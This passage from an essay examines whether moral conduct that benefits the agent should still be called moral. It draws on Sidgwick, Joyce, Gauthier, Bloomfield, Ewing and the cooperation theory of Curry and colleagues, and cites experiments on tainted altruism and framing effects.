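Hooker argues that moral requirements give us reasons regardless of what we want, and that these reasons are at least sometimes stronger than reasons of self-interest. But he reluctantly concludes that they are not always stronger. Finlay doubts that there is any neutral standpoint from which to rank the two. He thinks the nearest sensible question is which of them a person cares about more, and people will answer that differently.

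Kant's witness may care about both morality and his own interests. He has a good reason to refuse to lie, because his false evidence would destroy an innocent man, and a good reason to lie, because otherwise the ruler will hang him. If Sidgwick is right, the witness could reason perfectly and still not learn which he should do.

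## Whether conduct that pays should still be called moral

If the just God Sidgwick hoped for exists and makes up for whatever people lose by doing their duty, Kant's witness can refuse to lie and be sure of benefiting. A selfish person who knows this will behave exactly like a saint. Prudence, or good judgement about one's own interests, then recommends every act that morality requires, so it is no longer obvious what the word "morality" adds.

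People who hold only the weak no-conflict claim face a smaller version of this problem. A critic can say that the local mechanic, whose honesty keeps customers, is just running his business well, and that we should save the word "moral" for an honest mechanic beside the motorway, whose customers are unlikely to return.

Alexander (1985), in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, doubts that people would ever have formed ideas of right and wrong if their interests had never conflicted. He also thinks the concept of morality implies self-sacrifice. Not every moral act has to involve it, but he expects a moral person to bear some net losses over a lifetime. On this view, sending an honest bill can be moral even if it benefits the sender, but people might never have needed the word "moral" if honesty had always benefited them.

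Two expressions can apply to exactly the same things without meaning the same. Perhaps every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". The philosopher Richard Joyce relies on this distinction in "Morality, Schmorality" (2007). He is willing to suppose that wrongdoing always and necessarily harms the wrongdoer, in proportion to how wrong it is. He denies only that being wrong consists in harming oneself.

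### A beating that nobody discovers

Carlsmith, writing about Gauthier, describes a bored egoist who finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. We can ask whether the beating would still be wrong if it benefited the attacker, whether he should feel guilt or only regret, and whose welfare explains why it was wrong.

If "wrong" just means "imprudent", the beating is wrong only if it leaves the attacker worse off. Joyce gives a milder example, in which Ernie wants to eat biscuits in Bert's bed and Bert will take revenge if he does. Eating them is imprudent if Ernie would suffer for it, even if Bert somehow would not, but it is not imprudent if only Bert would suffer.

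Joyce then considers an SS guard who herds Jewish children into a gas chamber. If wrongness were imprudence, the guard's act would be wrong because of what it did to him. How wrong it was would depend on how badly he damaged himself, and it would not be wrong at all if he escaped unharmed. Joyce finds this monstrous, even if the guard did damage himself.

Someone who thinks wrongdoers always lose will say that nobody can benefit from beating another person. But most people are far more certain that the beating is wrong than that the attacker will suffer for it. Unlike with an investment, they don't feel they need to see how things turn out for him before judging it.

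A person who has only harmed himself typically thinks "I'm so stupid" rather than feeling guilty, and others pity him. Carlsmith points out that we don't blame or punish people for saving too little for retirement. Joyce adds that if a man who attacked a homeless man were his own main victim, he could make amends by treating himself to a relaxing holiday. But we think he owes the homeless man an apology and probably some money.

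Feelings alone are weak evidence, since someone from a strict family may feel guilty about dancing on a Sunday. The test is whether guilt is fitting, and it seems fitting in the alley case because the attacker hurt somebody else.

On Gauthier's theory, the homeless man's injuries matter because he would not have agreed to terms that allowed the beating, and a person disposed to violate fair terms loses the benefits of cooperation. The man's pain helps explain why the beating is wrong, but only as a step towards the attacker's loss. Carlsmith objects that this explanation no longer centres on the victim.

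Carlsmith once thought this objection decisive but has since softened his view. Gauthier doesn't forbid anyone to care about the homeless man for his own sake. He wants a reason that also applies to people who don't care. If all reasons depend on what a person cares about, as Gauthier assumes, then a reason for someone who doesn't care about the man has to appeal to something else that person cares about, and it will always seem to be about the wrong thing. That is a good defence of Gauthier's project, but it doesn't make the attacker's lost benefits a better explanation of why the beating was wrong.

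### Showing that a duty pays

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard made a more general form of this objection in the early twentieth century. He asks us to imagine lying in bed, unwilling to get up, then thinking of some large gain from getting up. The thought may make us less unwilling, but it doesn't convince us that we have a duty to get up. Similarly, if someone doubts that he ought to keep a promise, we may make him want to keep it by showing that he would gain from it, but we won't have shown that he ought to.

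Shaver thinks this version is weak. An egoist can say that you ought to get up whether or not you want to, because your life will go better if you do. Egoism is therefore more than advice about how to satisfy the desires a person happens to have.

Shaver finds the best version in a later philosopher, A. C. Ewing. Ewing argues that even if hurting others never makes me happier, this isn't the main reason it is wrong. Needlessly and intentionally hurting someone else is enough to make an act wrong, whether or not it also hurts me. Someone could fully accept the strong no-conflict claim and still agree with Ewing, because his argument is about why acts are right or wrong, not which acts are.

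An egoist may answer that Ewing has assumed what egoists deny. Shaver replies that the force of this objection depends on what the egoist is trying to do. Many egoists want to reassure us that our ordinary moral beliefs are true. They can't do this just by showing that doing our duty benefits us, because those beliefs include beliefs about why we have our duties. Other egoists are willing to say that our beliefs are mistaken, but then they need an argument whose premises are more certain than the belief that another person's pain is a reason not to cause it. Shaver admits that Ewing has no reply to an egoist who doesn't share that belief.

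None of this implies that conduct stops being moral when it pays. If I borrow €50 from a customer and will lose her business unless I repay it, I still have a duty to repay it because I borrowed it. Keeping her business is another reason to repay it. On Ewing's view, the mechanic around the corner does the right thing when he sends an honest bill, since the customer doesn't owe him for a repair the car didn't need.

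### Egoists who keep the word

Rand keeps the words "morality" and "selfishness" but redefines selfishness as concern with one's own interests, which leaves out the disregard for other people that most of us mean by it. The philosopher Ben Bayer defends a similar combination against Joyce, arguing that egoism can pass Joyce's tests for a moral theory, including the test about hypothetical cases, if self-interest means human flourishing, psychological as well as material. If Bayer is right, Joyce's argument works at most against non-egoistic moralities.

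An egoist of this kind can say that nobody could beat the homeless man and flourish, because being cruel is itself a way of living badly. The beating could then never benefit the attacker overall, so egoism would never permit it. This reply works only if cruelty always harms the attacker more than he could gain from it, and Badhwar gave good reasons to doubt that.

The egoist still has to explain why beating the homeless man is a way of living badly when boxing with a willing partner is not. The obvious answer is that the man didn't agree to it and got hurt. But if his injuries can explain why the beating is bad for the attacker, it is hard to see why they can't directly explain why it is wrong. The theory now gives the right verdict, but through an unnecessary step. Ewing made a related complaint when he asked whether someone who decides everything by its effects on their own character wouldn't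 be more of a prig than a saint.

Bloomfield (2013), in *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, argues that the problem is Joyce's idea of morality. Joyce is an error theorist, who thinks moral statements ascribe properties that nothing has, so none of them is true. One reason for thinking this is that morality seems to have authority over people even when obeying it is bad for them, and it is hard to see where such authority could come from. Bloomfield replies that this puzzle arises only if we define morality as a social check on self-interest. Following the historian Terence Irwin, he traces the split between morality and self-interest to Duns Scotus, a medieval theologian who thought that people could not freely choose justice over their own advantage if happiness were their highest end.

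Bloomfield prefers an older conception of morality that starts from Socrates' question of how I ought to live. The answer includes how I should treat myself as well as how I should treat others. One of his examples is Herbert Freeman, whose mother died while they were stranded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Armed National Guardsmen ordered Freeman onto a bus before he could pay his last respects. He had to weigh his duty to her against his own safety and self-respect, and he got on the bus. Bloomfield thinks all of these were moral considerations, and that it would be invidious to call some of them merely prudential.

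This seems right, and it counts against the view that an act is moral only if the agent loses by it. But Joyce can accept it, since he allows that people may have moral duties to themselves. Whether Freeman's own safety mattered morally is a different question from whether his mother mattered only because honouring her was part of his own best life.

Joyce anticipated the reply that everyone wants to live well. He holds that moral demands are special because nobody can escape them by citing unusual aims. Bloomfield answers that the demands of the best life are just as hard to escape, because a person who would rather be rich or famous may be wrong about what is good for him. If people turned out to live best when they treat everyone with good will, these demands would have the same content as Kant's and apply to the same people. Bloomfield concludes that refusing to call them moral would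 then draw a distinction with no practical consequences.

But what the attacker should do afterwards could depend on what his main mistake was. If it was living badly, it would make sense for him to begin by repairing his character, and he might do this best by moving away and never thinking about the alley again. If it was hurting someone, he should begin with the person he hurt. Bloomfield can say that the best life includes making amends, and it probably does, but again that seems to be because of what the attacker did to the other man.

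Bloomfield also defines "morality" very broadly. He says a person's morality consists of whatever values have final authority for that person, so free riders and torturers have moralities too, although bad ones. The attacker therefore has a morality, and calling an act part of someone's morality doesn't recommend it. To recommend an act, Bloomfield needs what he calls ultimate morality, meaning the values that would really give a person the best possible life. By definition, ultimate morality never requires a sacrifice, because an act that the best life requires can't leave the agent worse off than an alternative would.

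### Morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation

Some anthropologists have a different reason for calling conduct that pays "moral". In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Game theory describes several such problems, and the researchers expect each to have its own moral rules. For example, people who gain by trading favours need a rule about returning them, and two people who might fight over a field do better if both accept that it belongs to whoever had it first.

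"Is It Good to Cooperate?" tested whether cooperation is considered morally good by searching ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The records presented one of these behaviours as morally good or bad in 962 cases, and as good in 961 of them.

| Behaviour | Passages presenting it as good | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
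| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |

The exception is a passage about Chuuk, in Micronesia, that describes stealing openly as admirable because it shows that the thief isn't afraid. Seven other passages about the same society describe respect for property approvingly.

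The result is impressive, but less surprising than the figure of 961 makes it seem. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and an ethnographer who uses such a phrase has already chosen a favourable word. Two of the three coders had also helped develop the theory. The third, who did not know the hypothesis, initially agreed with them only moderately about which passages counted, although they never disagreed about whether a passage was favourable. An empty cell is also weak evidence that a society lacks a value, because societies with more pages in the archive tended to show more of the seven values.

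The study shows that people widely approve of these seven kinds of cooperation, but it can't show that morality consists of nothing else, because the researchers didn't look for anything else. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere care about what happens to corpses and about who has sex with whom, and that someone outraged by a man who has sex with a pig isn't objecting that the man cooperates badly. Bloom also asks why people see cooperation as a duty and not just as something they like, such as ice cream. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules prevent mutual gains. A ban on selling kidneys, for example, stops a willing seller from dealing with a buyer who would otherwise die, and many people support it because they think the body is sacred.

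Curry and colleagues reply that some of these rules may turn out to serve cooperation. Rules about corpses, for instance, may protect public health. That is possible, but if they can always find a cooperative purpose for a rule after the fact, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

Even if the theory is true, it doesn't follow that moral conduct benefits the person who does it. The theory explains why natural selection and culture favoured certain behaviour, and natural selection favours whatever spreads genes. A mother who drowns while saving her three children may leave more copies of her genes than if she had stayed on the bank, but she loses the rest of her life. Alexander calls parental care genetically selfish because it spreads the parent's genes, even when the parent is worse off. As the terms are used here, such care can be a sacrifice, and the mother need not be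 selfish. A soldier can lose just as much through bravery in battle, which Curry and colleagues count as cooperative.

The theory also gives an odd account of the beating in the alley. Curry and colleagues deny that harming people is a basic moral wrong. In their view, harm is bad when it is uncooperative, good when it is punishment or self-defence, and neutral in some kinds of competition. They would rightly count the beating as uncooperative. But the beating would seem no less wrong if the homeless man belonged to none of the attacker's groups and had nothing to offer him.

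### Whether to split the word

Carlsmith concludes that we should call the rules Gauthier defends "cooperation" rather than "morality", mainly because of cases like Big and Little. A rule that protects Little only while he is useful isn't the rule most people thought they were defending. Carlsmith also imagines a machine with no consciousness that is worth trading with and strongly prefers that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. Under Gauthier's theory, our reason to leave the gummy bears at home is the same kind of reason we have not to beat the homeless man. Carlsmith admires cooperation and thinks it helps prevent wars, but he thinks calling it "morality" would hide the difference between these cases.

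Other writers would divide morality itself. The essayist Raemon distinguishes morality as a tool for coordination from doing what one thinks is right out of empathy or principle. Raemon drew this distinction after asking whether it would be better for a scientist in a dishonest field to become unusually honest or to stop eating meat. Scientists have a selfish reason to insist on honesty from one another, because it lets them work together, but the animals can offer them nothing in return. Raemon argues that coordination has to come first, because people who constantly cheat others in their own group have little left over to help outsiders.

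Richard Ngo similarly distinguishes caring about others' welfare from cooperating with them, which involves respecting their ability to pursue their own goals. (He adds deference to trustworthy people more capable than oneself.) Care makes most sense towards animals, infants and future people, who can't bargain with us, and cooperation towards people with abilities like our own. Ngo warns that someone who cares for equals without cooperating with them will come into conflict with them, since they may have other goals or their own ideas about what is good for them.

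This division explains much of the disagreement over whether morality pays. Writers who think it does usually have promises, trade and honesty in mind, while those who think it doesn't tend to discuss famine relief and animals, and both groups can be mostly right about their own examples.

However, we can't tell care from cooperation by whether an act benefits us. Suppose a dying man asks a friend to scatter his ashes in a distant sea, and she promises she will. After his death, she could pour them into the nearest river without anyone finding out. Keeping promises is a central part of cooperation, but to keep this one she must give up a week and buy a plane ticket, and he will never be able to return the favour. Care, meanwhile, can benefit the person who gives it, and a grandmother's care for her grandchildren may be the best thing in her life. The beating in the alley is a failure of both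 care and cooperation, and few people would feel any need to decide which word describes it better.

### Credit for helpers who gain

In "Tainted Altruism" (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain report four experiments on how people judge helpers who benefit from helping. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace, either a homeless shelter or a coffee shop, because he hoped to win her affection. Those who read about the shelter rated him less moral, although his motive was the same and he had helped people in need.

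Participants who read both the shelter and coffee shop versions no longer rated the man lower for volunteering at the shelter. According to Newman and Cain, when a helper gains, people compare him with someone who would have helped for nothing, and he looks bad by comparison. When someone in a coffee shop gains, people don't think of charity. Reminding people that a company could have given nothing to charity made them judge its profitable giving less harshly. The harsher judgment therefore seems to depend partly on what people compare the act with, and many drop it when they think of a different comparison.

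People don't always think less of helpers who gain from helping. In "Good Deeds Gone Bad" (2018), Ryan Carlson and Jamil Zaki compared benefits that helpers sought with benefits that simply followed from helping, and found that people cared more about the motive. In six studies for "Selfish or Selfless?" (2014), Alixandra Barasch and colleagues found that people gave helpers credit for acting out of emotion, even when helping made them feel good. Participants seem to have taken the good feeling as a sign of real concern. They judged helpers who expected money or a better reputation differently.

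These findings fit Butler's point that enjoying someone's rescue doesn't show that the enjoyment was the motive. They also suggest that ordinary people don't think an act has to hurt the person who does it in order to be moral. But the participants were mostly judging a person's character, and we can doubt someone's character while accepting that he did the right thing. If the volunteer stopped going to the shelter because people thought less of him for it, the residents would be worse off without anyone becoming more virtuous.

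### What moral language does

There is also a practical reason to keep calling such conduct moral. A treasurer who refrains from stealing only because it is a bad bet has to reconsider whenever the odds change. If she thinks of stealing as wrong, she can refuse to reconsider, even when she finds the safe open. This protects her from the mistake Hume's knave is prone to make, which is thinking a fraud is safe because he wants the money.

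Even Joyce, who thinks that no moral statement is true, recommends keeping morality as a useful fiction. Morris (2025) explains in *Morality* that error theorists face the "Now What?" problem of what to do with our moral commitments once we believe they are false. Joyce doesn't think people would turn to crime without them. He compares the error theorist to an atheist, who rejects the commandment not to kill as a command from God but may be as unwilling to kill as the Pope. The worry is only that compassion and prudence may be weaker without moral thoughts to support them.

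Some evidence suggests that people follow a rule less when they see the penalty for breaking it as a price. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting and now felt that they were paying for a service. But parents may also have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

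Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play the same prisoner's dilemma under different names. About two thirds cooperated at first when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". "Social Framing Effects" (2012), by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in which the difference vanished when participants moved one after the other. This suggests that the name mainly changed what people expected their partners to do, rather than their motives. Moral language may work the same way, by giving honest people a reason to expect honesty from each other.

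People can also use moral language to get more for themselves. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Alexander expects people to praise indiscriminate altruism because they gain when others give too much. So even if a moral rule protects the club from its treasurer's calculations, the members may still decide which rule to call fair by working out which one benefits them.

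### Why usage alone can't settle the question

Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either side. Finlay analyses morality as essentially concerned with others, and it does sound odd to say that a man who skips the dentist has acted immorally. But people also say that a woman exhausted by a demanding parent ought to consider herself. Bloomfield, who takes the example from the philosopher W. D. Falk, interprets this as moral advice.

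Even if everyone used the word "moral" in the same way, they could have good reasons to change how they use it. "Atom" originally meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. "Witch" meant someone with magical powers, and when people stopped believing in such powers, most concluded that there had never been any witches. If we discovered that right conduct always paid, we would have to decide whether to keep calling the same conduct "moral", as physicists did with "atom", or to say that nothing had ever been moral in the demanding sense, as most people did with "witch". Joyce thinks we can stretch a word too far, and he compares calling prudence "morality" to calling love "God" so that nobody has to be an atheist. But how far we can stretch a word depends on what we need it for.

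The choice of word also leaves the practical questions open. Two people can disagree about whether an honest bill is "moral" only if the mechanic loses something by it, yet agree on what each mechanic did, what he gained or lost, and whether the customer had a right to an honest bill. People who both call honesty moral may still disagree about whether the mechanic beside the motorway has any reason to be honest, and they can't resolve that by defining "moral" better.
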